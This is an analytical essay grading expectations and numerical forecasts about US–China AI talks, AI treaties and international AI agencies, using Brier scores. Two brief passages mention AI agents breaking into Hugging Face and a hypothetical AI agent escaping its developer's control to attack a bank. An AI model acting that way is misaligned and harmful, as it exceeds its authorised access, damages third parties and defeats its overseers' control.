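In mid-2026 the Council on Foreign Relations published a survey of 350 foreign policy experts about what they expected AI governance to look like in 2035. More than 80% expected it to be fragmented. They considered an agreement between the United States and China the most likely way to get binding rules, but Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, called such an agreement "a dim prospect" because relations between the two countries were poor.

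The two statements do not conflict. Suppose an expert gives a bilateral deal an 8% chance, a UN treaty 3% and an agreement among democracies 2%. The bilateral deal is the most likely of the three but still has a 92% chance of not happening. "Most likely option" is only a ranking, though newspaper readers can easily take it for a prediction that there will be a deal. "Dim" is Brandt and Segal's own comment, and they give no percentage for this answer. Without one, a grader can't compute a Brier score and will have to wait until 2035 for any verdict.

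The new dialogue is weak evidence that the experts were too pessimistic, because they were asked about binding rules and nothing the two governments agreed to in September or November is binding. A bilateral deal would also be awkward for China diplomatically. Chinese officials say the UN should have the central role in AI governance, and such a deal would leave out the developing countries whose support China wants.

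In the same survey, more than 70% of the experts saw a serious accident as the most likely trigger for change. The return of the talks is a partial counterexample, because a jump in capabilities seems to have been enough to prompt it. Bessent mentioned Mythos when he explained the plan for talks in May, and a Chinese government-linked institute cited the same model in an essay before the summit. The most serious known incident of the year, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, may have made the incident channel more attractive, but it happened in the summer, after the presidents had agreed to talk, so it can't explain their decision. The experts could still be right about binding rules, which would be a much bigger change than a dialogue.

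### Whether a meeting without a text is a milestone

One argument for counting such meetings is that two governments that fear an accident need to know whom to call and how the other side will interpret the message. If a Chinese AI agent escaped its developer's control and attacked an American bank, officials in Washington would have hours to decide whether the attack was deliberate. It would help if they had already met their Chinese counterparts, even if those meetings had produced no document. Demanding a joint text can also make talks less useful, because diplomats spend the time arguing over words and technical experts become afraid to speak freely.

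Supporters can add that agreements usually need a period of unproductive talk. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, argued in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that regular contact between officials makes stability less dependent on the two leaders. A grader who recorded only agreed texts would miss the earlier talks that helped produce them.

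People who would not count the meetings as progress can cite the Geneva talks. Both sides described the talks in friendly terms, then did nothing further for two years. This broke no promises, because neither side had made any. Governments can easily hold meetings to look responsible while they continue to compete. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States again tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. If every conversation counts as progress, a forecast of progress can hardly fail, and forecasts will be scored as correct even if the talks have no effect on how anyone builds or uses AI.

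Governments can set up a channel and still not use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary, although the two militaries already had a line for such calls.

Whether the Geneva session met an expectation should depend on what the speaker expected. The commission in 2021 wanted a dialogue, so a session that both governments confirm is evidence that its call was answered. The newspapers in 2023 expected a pledge, which meetings alone cannot satisfy. A grader who records "talks held" and "text agreed" separately can credit the Geneva session without treating it as an agreement. The word "regular" needs a further test because a single session doesn't show that talks are regular. A fair minimum is that the governments have held a session and named a date for the next one.

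The incident channel needs its own test because it is useful only if it works. A grader should count this expectation as met when both governments confirm that the channel is working. Some commentators have compared it to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The memorandum that set up that line in June 1963 specified the cable route, a backup radio link and the equipment at each end, and the line was in service ten weeks later. Ten weeks have now passed since the September agreement, and neither government seems to have published comparable details. The delay is not yet a failure, because negotiators in 1963 had settled the technical questions before they signed.

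### Grading each expectation at its date

| Statement | Kind | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and China should hold a regular, high-level dialogue on emerging technologies (US commission, 2021) | Call | Partly met: one confirmed session, on AI only | Met in September 2026 |
| China and Russia should commit to human control of nuclear launches (US commission, 2021) | Call | Partly met: China in 2024 | Partly met |
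| Biden and Xi will pledge to ban AI in autonomous weapons and nuclear control (press, November 2023) | Forecast | Not met | Partly met: a weaker nuclear statement a year later |
| The governments will hold talks on AI (Biden and Xi, 2023) | Pledge | Met | Met |
| Talks can start within four to eight weeks (Bessent, May 2026) | Pledge | Not met: about 18 weeks | Met |
| The AI dialogue will meet again in November (both governments, September 2026) | Pledge | Unknown | Unknown |
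| The governments will set up an incident channel (both, September 2026) | Pledge | Undecided: no date | Undecided |
| A US–China deal is the likeliest route to binding rules (350 experts, 2026) | Forecast | Undecided until 2035 | Undecided until 2035 |

When a statement was made can matter more than what it said. In 2022, when a forecasting crowd was also estimating the probability of a dialogue, "no regular dialogue soon" was a sound forecast. Suppose a sceptic repeated it every January, using "soon" to mean within the next twelve months. Each year's forecast could then be scored on a lenient reading, which uses the minimum test for "regular", or a strict one, which requires two confirmed sessions.

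| Forecast made in January | What followed that year | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No talks on AI | Right | Right |
| 2023 | A promise of talks | Right | Right |
| 2024 | One session, no date for another | Right | Right |
| 2025 | No talks on AI | Right | Right |
| 2026 | One session, with the next set for November | Undecided until 31 December | Wrong |

The sceptic was wrong in 2026 by the ordinary meaning of the words, because the United States and China set up a standing dialogue. On a strict reading, the verdict depends on whether the two governments confirm a second session before the year ends.

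A sceptic who gave "no dialogue" a 90% chance each year would have a Brier score of 0.01 for each of the first four years and, on the lenient reading, 0.81 for the fifth. The average is 0.17, which is better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, even though the sceptic missed the only year in which anything changed.

There were reasons to lower the 90% in January 2026. Apart from Geneva and the September session, every step in this history came at a meeting between the two presidents. They had met in person once a year from 2022 to 2025, but could meet up to four times in 2026, because they had planned to visit each other's countries and each was due to host a summit that the other could attend. Xi's government had listed AI as an area for cooperation in October 2025, and at Davos that January Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, publicly called for a revival of the official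 dialogue. An agreement was still uncertain, especially with Trump so reluctant to accept guardrails, but the presidents' planned meetings were a better basis for a new estimate than the four quiet years alone.

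## How the numerical forecasts have scored so far

Real forecasters doubted a US–China dialogue even more than the imaginary sceptic who always gave "no dialogue" 90%. One crowd gave "no" 99% in 2022 and was right. Other crowds scored nearly as well on AI treaties, but most of their good scores come from forecasts made close to a deadline, on questions where always answering "no" would have scored even better. The more informative forecasts, about an inspecting agency and a new safety organisation, may not be scored until 2029 or 2030.

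### How the Brier score works

As a formula, the Brier score for a yes-or-no question is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 |
| 15% | 0.7225 | 0.0225 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |

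Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and it means forecasters do best in the long run by giving their real opinion. Suppose a type of event happens 10% of the time. Someone who says 10% every time will average 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Someone who says 0% will average 0.1 × 1 = 0.10, and someone who says 30% will average 0.13. But the honest forecaster's lead over the one who says 0% is tiny, and it appears only once some of the events have happened, because until then a forecast of 0% scores perfectly.

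Scores from different websites are not always directly comparable. Some forecasting sites still use the formula that the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no" and so gives scores twice as high as the version that counts only one of them.

### The forecasts that can be scored

The oldest scorable forecast concerns the regular US-China dialogue that the US commission on AI had recommended in 2021. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next six months, will U.S. and China announce the establishment* (2022), 80 people estimated the chance that the two governments would announce a standing dialogue that included emerging technologies. The question was open from 31 January to 29 June 2022. The final forecast was 1%, and the governments did not announce a dialogue in that period.

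Metaculus, a site that combines volunteers' estimates into a community forecast, asked two questions about a US–China treaty. In *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), the treaty had to control or monitor AI development. *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* required only that both countries sign one. Both forecasts gave a 1% chance for the period before 2025, and both questions resolved "no". The closest the two countries came to a treaty was the November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes as the most significant advance in talks that had modest results.

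Metaculus also asked whether there would be a US–China AI treaty if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and whether there would be one if it did neither. Forecasters gave the treaty a 1% chance with a ban or forced sale and a 5% chance without. The first condition was met, so Metaculus cancelled the second question and only the 1% forecast counts.

Traders on Manifold bet play money, and the market price serves as the probability. In September 2024, Manifold's *A new international treaty on autonomous weapon systems by 2025-03-23?* stood at 38%. It would resolve "yes" only if states with at least half the world's population signed. One trader listed figures that put China, India, the EU, the United States and Russia at about 3.7 billion of the world's 8 billion people, so even if all of them had signed, it would not have been enough. The treaty clearly did not happen in time,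 since almost 18 months after the deadline Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported merely starting negotiations, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

Several smaller Manifold markets can also be scored. Accrue, a site that tracks such markets, lists the last prices of three about the Bletchley summit in *Markets by Tom DAVID* and of one about the Council of Europe's convention in *Markets by Scott*. Manifold's *Which country or union will be the first to open a national* includes a related market about a global watchdog in London. The remaining forecast is from Metaculus, where the user RyanBeck (2023) asked in *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies in advance* how many companies would say they intended to follow the G7 code of conduct.

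| Event | Source | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China announce a regular dialogue by mid-2022 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | June 2022 | 80 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| US and China are party to an AI treaty before 2025 | Metaculus | October 2024 | 22 by 2025 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| US and China sign an AI treaty before 2025 | Metaculus | 26 December 2024 | 19 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
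| US–China AI treaty, if TikTok is banned or sold | Metaculus | Final | 11 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons by March 2025 | Manifold | September 2024 | 8 | 38% | No | 0.1444 |
| Bletchley summit leads to an international institution | Accrue | Final, 2023 | 25 | 6% | No | 0.0036 |
| Global AI watchdog in London by January 2026 | Manifold | December 2025 | Unknown | 8% | No | 0.0064 |
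| China declines its invitation to Bletchley | Accrue | Final, 2023 | 37 | 2% | No | 0.0004 |
| Britain invites China to Bletchley | Accrue | Final, 2023 | 29 | 81% | Yes | 0.0361 |
| Canada signs the Council of Europe's convention before 2026 | Accrue | Final | 7 | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |
| One developer endorses the G7 code before 2025 | RyanBeck | Final, 2024 | 15 | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |

Two more questions have resolved but can't be scored without the crowd's probability. In Metaculus' *Will top institutions participating in the UK’s global AI Safety Summit make*, 43 people forecast whether the Bletchley participants would make "concrete and meaningful commitments" on safety. It resolved "no", although ten countries, the EU and leading companies had agreed at the summit to work together on testing. Because "meaningful" is vague, forecasters had to predict how the judge would interpret it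 as well as what the summit would produce. Metaculus' *Will the Global Partnership on AI be active by the following years?* resolved "yes" for 2026, two years after the OECD absorbed the partnership.

### Closing forecasts and earlier ones

Most of these figures are last or nearly last forecasts, which say little about foresight. The forecast of 1% for a signed treaty dates from 26 December 2024, six days before the deadline. Suppose someone had thought in January 2024 that a treaty had a 50% chance of arriving that year and was equally likely to arrive at any time. With six days left and no treaty, the remaining chance would be

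1 − 0.5^(6/365) ≈ 0.011

This person would also have said 1% by then and received the same score of 0.0001. Scored in January, they would have received 0.25.

A grader should therefore use the forecast at opening or at a fixed lead time, such as six months before the deadline. An opening forecast may come from only one or two people, so it is better to wait about a week for others to join. A fixed lead time makes questions of different lengths easier to compare. The RAND question was open for five months and the "party to" question for almost ten months before its first deadline, so even their opening forecasts were not equally hard.

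Metaculus's score for the "party to" question covers earlier forecasts as well as the closing one. A yes-or-no forecast earns 100 × (1 + log₂ q) points, where q is the probability assigned to what happened, and Metaculus averages the points over the life of the question. A 50% forecast earns 0 points, and certainty in the right answer earns 100. The community scored 98.2, so q was about 0.988 on average. Forecasters therefore gave a treaty only about a 1.2% chance on average, and they were already sceptical before the last week. The 1% on the RAND question is only a final figure, but a grader could take an earlier value from the archive of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, now closed, which records how the crowd's forecasts moved on each of its 298 scored questions.

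The last forecast on a question can mean little. On Metaculus' G7 question, *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies in advance*, the final forecasts were 99% for one company and 0.1% for every higher number. Forecasters are rarely that certain, so they had probably just counted the companies that had already endorsed the code.

The autonomous weapons market had the opposite problem. If traders thought in September 2024 that a treaty had a 38% chance within six months, they should have lowered that to about 8% by late February, with a month left and no treaty. The price in Manifold's market was still 29%. Only nine people had traded, for very small amounts of play money, so nobody had much reason to correct it. Using the February price would improve the score from 0.1444 to 0.0841, but neither score is strong evidence of what informed people expected.

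### Why a run of "no" outcomes proves little

The first seven rows of the table cover things that several governments would have had to create together, and none of them were created. The average Brier score for these rows is 0.022. Someone who knew nothing about AI or diplomacy would have scored a perfect 0 by forecasting 0% every time.

The crowds may well have been right to say 1%, but we can't confirm that from the outcomes. Forecasters are calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. We can only check this if some of the events happen. Suppose each of the seven events had the same real chance of happening, independently of the others.

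| Real chance of each event | Chance that none of the seven happens |
|---|---|
| 1% | 93% |
| 10% | 48% |
| 20% | 21% |

We would expect seven failures if the real chance was 1%, but they would also be unsurprising if it was 10%. For a real chance of 10%, the last column would fall below 5% only after 29 failures in a row. The seven are also not independent. Three of them are versions of the same question about a US–China treaty, so they amount to about five separate tests.

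A forecaster who always says 0% gets the worst possible score on each of the three "yes" outcomes. Over all 11 rows, this forecaster averages 0.27 and the crowds average 0.017. The difference is large, but the three outcomes were easy to achieve. Britain could invite China on its own, Canada could sign a convention that was already open, and one company could endorse a code. For two of the three, the last forecast was 99%, most likely because the news was already out.

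The table has no forecast of a step that needed many governments, looked uncertain beforehand and then happened. Two such steps were the Council of Europe opening its AI convention for signature in 2024 and the UN General Assembly setting up its scientific panel on AI in 2025. A forecast of either, made a year or two ahead, would be more useful than another forecast of 1% for a treaty between the United States and China. People who write forecasting questions seem to prefer dramatic outcomes, which are also the least likely, so any crowd that doubts them looks accurate.

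### The 2023 workshop and the American reporting rule

The worst score belongs to the forecasts from a two-day workshop that Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held in spring 2023 on which policies might reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. About 20 people took part, some professional forecasters and others specialists in AI or policy, and an average of five or six answered each question. Metaculus published the medians and warned that they had "low to moderate resilience", meaning that new information could easily have changed them.

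The participants gave a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty by 2030 requiring mutual transparency over large training runs. That question is still open. They also gave a 15% chance that reporting large training runs would be compulsory by 2026.

About six months later, on 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the US government about training runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The forecast therefore scores 0.7225, nearly four times the total for all 11 rows of the table.

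One miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven. The score also depends on what "by 2026" meant. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so if a rule had to be in force on 1 January 2026, the forecast scores an excellent 0.0225. But the workshop summary lists the forecast among policies that governments might implement by a certain year, and Biden's government did implement this one, so 0.7225 is the more appropriate score.

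The workshop's broader conclusion may have held up better. Participants thought that "meaningful" American action, defined as action that would reduce the risk to humanity's survival by more than a trivial amount, was unlikely before 2027. A reporting rule that lasted less than 15 months might not qualify. The forecasters also underestimated what a president could do alone, as Biden did, which is a different mistake from underestimating how soon governments would agree on a treaty.

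The result of another workshop forecast depends on who judges it. Participants gave a 50% chance that three of the largest AI companies would jointly commit to constrain the development or deployment of AI capabilities before 2027. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to hold back models that exceeded their risk limits, which seems to count as a "yes". But Metaculus lists a similar question, with a deadline of 2026, as resolved "no". The workshop forecast scores 0.25 either way because it was 50%.

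### An inspecting agency or a new safety organisation before 2030

Crowds have given much higher odds to new institutions than to a treaty between the two superpowers. In late 2024, 69 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA, for oversight of transformative* (2023) put the chance of such an agency before 2030 at 50%. Individual forecasts ranged from 20% to 65%. By mid-2026 the forecast had fallen slightly.

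| Date | Agency like the IAEA before 2030 | New AI safety organisation before 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 50% | |
| September 2025 | | 52%, then 46% |
| October 2025 | | 40% |
| Mid-2026 | 42% and 47% | 49% |

Both mid-2026 figures for the agency come from Metaculus, one when 86 people had taken part and the other when 87 had. They differ by five points although the number of participants barely changed, which suggests that small movements in these forecasts are mostly noise. The fall from 50% to somewhere in the forties could easily be noise too.

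Other groups gave different answers about the agency. Only six people answered this question when Metaculus ran it as part of a set with the news site Vox in December 2024. In *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA, for oversight of transformative*, the median respondent gave 30% and guessed that the crowd's median would be 40%. Manifold's copy of the question stood at 66% a year later. The wording was nearly the same, so most of the difference between 30% and 66% must come from who answered and when.

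A forecast of around 45% looks high for an agency with powers similar to the nuclear agency's. No negotiations have begun, and the deadline is three years away. The best argument for a figure that high is that 21 countries called in September 2026 for governments to consider a body that would set AI standards and verify compliance. But neither AI superpower signed the call, and even at the nuclear agency's pace, the founding treaty would not be in force until May 2030, five months after the deadline.

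Of two forecasts, the one closer to the real chance gets a better Brier score on average. If the crowd says 47% and a doubter says 5%, the crowd's forecast is better only if the real chance is above 26%, the midpoint. One outcome in 2030 won't reveal the real chance, but a reader who thinks it is well below one in four should expect the doubter to score better.

A new AI safety organisation should be easier to create, because it needs only three G7 members and no inspectors. Metaculus forecasts the chance of this in *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety*. On 3 September 2025, it opened a side question, *Will the community prediction be higher than 52.00% on 2025-09-11* (2025), on whether that forecast would rise above 52%. It did not, and the forecast then fell to 46% and to 40% in October. The forecast was 35% when 86 people had taken part, and was back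 up to 49% by mid-2026, when 90 had.

Three of the four main reasons listed beside the 35% forecast were about opposition from the American government or its adviser David Sacks. The fourth was that an AI disaster could force countries to cooperate. Forecasters may have put too much weight on American opposition, because Canada, Germany and any other G7 member could found such an organisation without the United States, and the leaders of Canada and Germany both signed the September call. The 49% forecast therefore seems more reasonable than the similar figure for an inspecting agency.

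Manifold's forecasts are not always consistent with each other. In December 2025, its market *Will a international AI watchdog body enter into force by May 30* gave a 64% chance that a watchdog modelled on the nuclear agency would be in force by the end of May 2027. Another Manifold market that month gave only a 40% chance of a global organisation for AI safety and regulation by the end of 2028. A watchdog that existed in 2027 would almost certainly count as such an organisation, so the second probability should have been at least as high as the first. Manifold advertises that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability, but a site-wide average is weak evidence of the accuracy of a market with 20 traders.

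A market's price may not be a forecast if nobody has traded. Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026) showed 25% before any trades, while the automated system that wrote the question estimated the chance at 7%. A grader should leave out markets with no trades and give little weight to those with only a few.

### "Signed" and "party to"

The two Metaculus questions about a US–China treaty differ in little more than a verb, but they produced quite different forecasts in late 2024.

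| | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries have signed (December 2024) | 35% | 58% | 70% |
| Both countries are party (October 2024) | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Second forecast divided by the first | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Some gap makes sense, because a country that signs a treaty usually has to ratify it before becoming party to it. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but neither has ratified it. A question about whether they would sign it would have resolved "yes" that year, while a question about whether they would become party to it would still be open.

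The last row of the table stays almost flat, though. If forecasters were mainly thinking of slow ratification, the two forecasts should move closer together over time, because a treaty signed in 2029 might well have been ratified by 2040. So either the forecasters expected nearly half of such treaties never to be ratified, or the two questions attracted different people. With about 20 forecasters on each question, a few optimists on one of them could account for much of the gap.

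Later forecasts support the same conclusion. A 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* put the chance by 2030 at 26% for "signed" and 16% for "party to". By June 2026, what appears to be the "signed" version had fallen to 12%, 23 points below its 2024 level. That drop, with no change in wording, is larger than the 15-point gap between the two wordings in 2024. The difference in verb explains why one forecast should be lower than the other, but not the size of the gap.

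The difference between "signed" and "party to" can still decide the score. If the two countries sign a treaty in 2029 but have not ratified it by the deadline, the 35% forecast for "signed" will score 0.4225 and the 20% forecast for "party to" will score 0.04. If there is no treaty, they will score 0.1225 and 0.04.

Forecasts are also lower, as they should be, when a treaty must do more to count. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree before 2029 to limit frontier AI development, and a 5% chance of a treaty before 2030 to limit artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. More than 100 people had forecast on each question. The forecast for a related question, whether the United States will sign a ban on autonomous weapons before 2031, fell from 11% in December 2024 to 5% in October 2025 (Metaculus,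 *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal*, 2021).

In Struct's *Will Trump announce a US-China AI safety channel*, seven traders bet on whether Trump or his administration would definitively announce an AI safety channel or dialogue by 22 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced a dialogue three days before the deadline, but the bet required an announcement from the American side. The main American statement was Scott Bessent's remark that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking", quoted in Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. The outcome depends on whether that remark counts as an announcement or only as a statement of intent.

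The Manifold market on an AI watchdog by May 2027 could also end in a dispute. Its rules require the body to come into legal force and at least two major news sources to liken it to the International Atomic Energy Agency after the first country ratifies. They do not require the United States or China to join, or the watchdog to inspect anything. China's new World AI Cooperation Organization is apparently one ratification away from coming into force. After that, two loose comparisons in major news sources could resolve the market to "yes", even if the organization has no inspectors. But the rules also require the articles to be available by 31 May 2023, presumably a slip for 2027, and on a literal reading no article could qualify.

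## Comparing the cases: where expectations ran too high and too low

The clearest pattern is that governments have created several of the panels, forums and meetings that people expected, but no international body that can prohibit or inspect AI. It also seems plausible that governments were slower than expected, that people underrated advisory bodies, and that observers misjudged the US government, but these patterns have less support. The results depend partly on how strictly one grades the expectations.

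### How long each milestone took

The table below measures each wait from when an idea first had a prominent sponsor. Under the lenient reading, the wait ends when a body first meets or a treaty opens for signature. Under the strict reading, it ends when governments approve the panel's text, the treaty enters into force, or a series has had two meetings. A plus sign marks a wait that was still running on 5 December 2026.

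| Milestone | Clock starts | Lenient wait, in years | Strict wait, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty banning autonomous weapons | July 2015 | 11.4+ | 11.4+ |
| Scientific panel like the IPCC | June 2018 | 7.7 | 8.5+ |
| Binding treaty on AI and human rights | April 2022 | 2.4 | 4.7+ |
| Inspecting agency like the IAEA | May 2023 | 3.5+ | 3.5+ |
| Regular AI summits | September 2023 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
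| US–China government talks | November 2023 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| UN forum open to all governments | September 2024 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Leaving out the unfinished waits would make governments look faster than they are. On the strict reading, the median of the three finished waits is 0.7 years, but the median for all seven milestones is at least 3.5 years. On the lenient reading, including the unfinished waits raises the median from 1.8 to 2.4 years.

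The starting dates matter almost as much. The time to the US–China talks is counted from a promise by the two presidents, when the hardest part of the persuading was over. Counted from the US commission's call in March 2021, it would be 3.2 years instead of half a year. The human rights treaty would take 5.0 years instead of 2.4 if counted from 2019, when the Council of Europe set up its feasibility committee. With both changes, the lenient median would be at least 3.5 years.

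How long China's World AI Cooperation Organization took to form also depends on the starting date. It went from proposal to signing in under a year, or almost three years counting from an initiative that Xi proposed in 2023. According to Xinhua, Guterres called the organization a "natural development" of that initiative at its launch.

Treaties outside AI can have even larger gaps. KEI, a non-profit that works on intellectual property, traces the idea of a treaty on copyright exceptions for disabled people to a 1985 proposal by the expert Wanda Noel. Brazil, Ecuador and Paraguay formally proposed a text in 2009. Governments adopted the Marrakesh Treaty in 2013, four years after that text and 28 years after Noel's proposal.

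### Bodies and meetings came more easily than powers

Twenty of the graded statements fall fairly clearly into two groups. In 14, the speaker wanted or expected only a body or a meeting, such as a UN panel, another summit or a US–China dialogue. In the other six, it was a power to prohibit or inspect. The six are Chidambaram's global regulator, Guterres's agency, the 2015 weapons ban, Guterres's weapons treaty, the red lines campaign, and the press forecast that Biden and Xi would ban certain military uses of AI.

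| What the speaker wanted or expected | Reading | Met | Partly met | Not met | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A body or a meeting (14) | Strict | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| | Lenient | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A power to prohibit or inspect (6) | Strict | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| | Lenient | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The difference is large on the lenient reading. It points the same way on the strict reading but could easily be due to chance. Of the 16 statements with a strict verdict, four were fully met, all in the larger group. If powers made no difference, the chance of that happening would be 27%.

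The Council of Europe's convention fits neither group well. Ministers adopted a binding text, which counts against the pattern, but they let each country choose how to treat companies, and the convention is not yet in force. China's organisation is also a partial exception. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the organisation's founding agreement as a treaty, a firmer form than Erdélyi and Goldsmith asked for.

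It is less clear that anyone over-predicted powers. Five of the six statements about powers are calls for action, and the sixth, the newspaper story about Biden and Xi, is a forecast. Governments refused what campaigners wanted, but campaigners may have expected that. The Metaculus forecasts of 42% and 47% for an inspecting agency before 2030 are better evidence of high expectations, because those forecasters were not asking for anything. If no such agency exists by 2030, the forecasters will have been too optimistic about powers.

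### Missed deadlines

Governments were late with four dated pledges, one of which covered two summits.

| Pledge | Time promised | Time taken | Taken ÷ promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada and France launch their panel | 3 months | 13 months | About 4 |
| Council of Europe finishes its convention | 19 months | 25 months | 1.3 |
| South Korea co-hosts a summit | 6 months | 6.6 months | 1.1 |
| France hosts a summit | 12 months | 15 months | 1.3 |
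| US–China talks start | At most 8 weeks | About 18 weeks | 2.3 |

All five dates fail under the strict reading. The lenient reading can't test whether speakers expected progress too soon, because it counts late results as successes. A fairer version might allow 50% more time than the speaker promised. The convention and both summits would then pass, but the Canadian-French panel and the US–China talks would still fail. Governments were too optimistic about speed, but usually only by months.

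Some expectations were accurate. Governments held another summit in 2024, as they had promised at Bletchley, and Pouget and colleagues correctly predicted that the Global Digital Compact would include a panel that September.

Campaigners' expectations were much further off. They wanted negotiations on autonomous weapons to open in 2019, but seven years later states have agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument. Governments may be unusually slow on AI, or campaigners may have ignored how long treaties normally take. Timetables for treaties on other subjects help to distinguish between these explanations.

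KEI's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* lists about 50 agreements with the dates when they were concluded and took effect. For 19 agreements outside intellectual property, KEI calculated a median of 1.86 years between the two dates. Two of the listed dates are wrong. The landmine treaty took effect in 1999, not 2009, and the Convention on Cybercrime in July 2004, not January. Correcting these dates lowers the median to 1.81 years and the mean from 3.4 to 2.9.

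The AI convention was concluded about two and a half years ago and has not yet taken effect. Twelve of these 19 agreements took effect in less time than that. The other seven took longer, including the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which took almost 11 years. The AI convention is therefore slower than most, but not unusually slow.

Arms control takes longer still. For *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts, studied ten arms control treaties, and found that most had been decades in the making, with officials working on definitions and verification until political conditions allowed a deal. By that standard, an 11-year wait for a treaty on autonomous weapons is ordinary. This is better evidence that the campaigners' dates were unrealistic than that AI is a special case.

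Campaigners are not always too optimistic, though. In April 2013, a week after the UN General Assembly approved the Arms Trade Treaty, the news agency IPS published *Arms Trade Treaty May Take Years to Be Legally Binding*, about how long the treaty would take to get the 50 ratifications it needed. Palitha Kohona, a former head of the UN's treaty section, said it was difficult to tell, while the campaigner Katherine Prizeman thought 50 was achievable within the next few years. The treaty took effect in December 2014, less than 21 months after the vote, so Prizeman was right and the headline was too pessimistic.

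People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. They are usually less optimistic about other people's tasks. This pattern fits both the late pledges, whose dates governments set for themselves, and the forecasting crowds who doubted that others would sign a treaty. It does not explain the dates that Guterres and the red lines campaign set for others.

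### Little evidence that people underrated advisory bodies

Three cases suggest that people expected too little of advisory and voluntary arrangements, but none is strong evidence. We have only Sunak's word that some people thought an agreement with China at Bletchley impossible. Chivot's pessimistic forecast concerned a body that never existed. Luke Kemp and others proposed less frequent reports than the UN panel now has to write, but they were not predicting how often such a panel would report.

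Expectations ran too high in several other cases. The Canadian-French panel started late and with a different job than expected, the network of AI safety institutes never became as inclusive as governments had promised, and nobody has set up the small summit secretariat that the Oxford researchers wanted.

The pattern disappears if we require the UN panel to match the IPCC, because it doesn't, and no one can have underestimated something that hasn't arrived. If we accept a looser match, the pattern is possible but unproven, because the scored forecasts include no early odds for the UN panel or the human rights convention.

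The UN's 193 members set up a global forum on AI within two years of promising it, though the number of governments involved would have been a good reason to expect a longer wait. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements and found that talks lasted longer when more countries took part and when they came from different regions. Trade deals oblige countries to open their markets, whereas the UN forum obliges them to do very little, so the number of participants probably matters less when the demands are low.

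### Surprises from Washington

American policy seems to have exceeded some expectations and fallen short of others. Biden ordered developers to report large training runs, which the 2023 forecasting workshop had given only a 15% chance. In 2026 the Trump administration agreed to an AI dialogue with China while rejecting global governance of AI. But Trump also revoked Biden's order, and in 2025 he did not restart the broad dialogue with China that many people had expected.

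These cases look less convincing when graded on both a lenient and a strict reading. Whether the reporting forecast was correct depends on whether the rule had to survive until 2026. The US–China dialogue counts as regular on a lenient reading, but the strict reading is still undecided. The failed restart in 2025 is clear on both readings, but the evidence that people expected it comes from a later article, not from forecasts made at the time.

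One clear counterexample is the forecast of about a 1% chance of a US–China treaty before 2025, which was right under Biden. The same forecast, repeated after Trump returned to office, would also have held up so far.

The pattern is also too easy to confirm, because if surprises in both directions count, every error about the United States supports it. A proper test would compare forecasts about American decisions with equally early forecasts about British, Chinese or European ones. If the errors about American decisions were larger, those decisions would be unusually hard to predict. The 11 scored forecasts can't support that comparison because most were made close to their deadlines.

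### Calls, pledges and forecasts compared

The count covers 15 calls, 15 pledges and six forecasts in words. It excludes Chivot's forecast, because no grader can settle it, and the Oxford summit proposals, because including them would count one paper five times. The "open" category combines "undecided" and "unknown".

| Kind | Reading | Met | Partly met | Not met | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
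| Calls (15) | Strict | 1 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| | Lenient | 5 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Pledges (15) | Strict | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| | Lenient | 9 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Forecasts in words (6) | Strict | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
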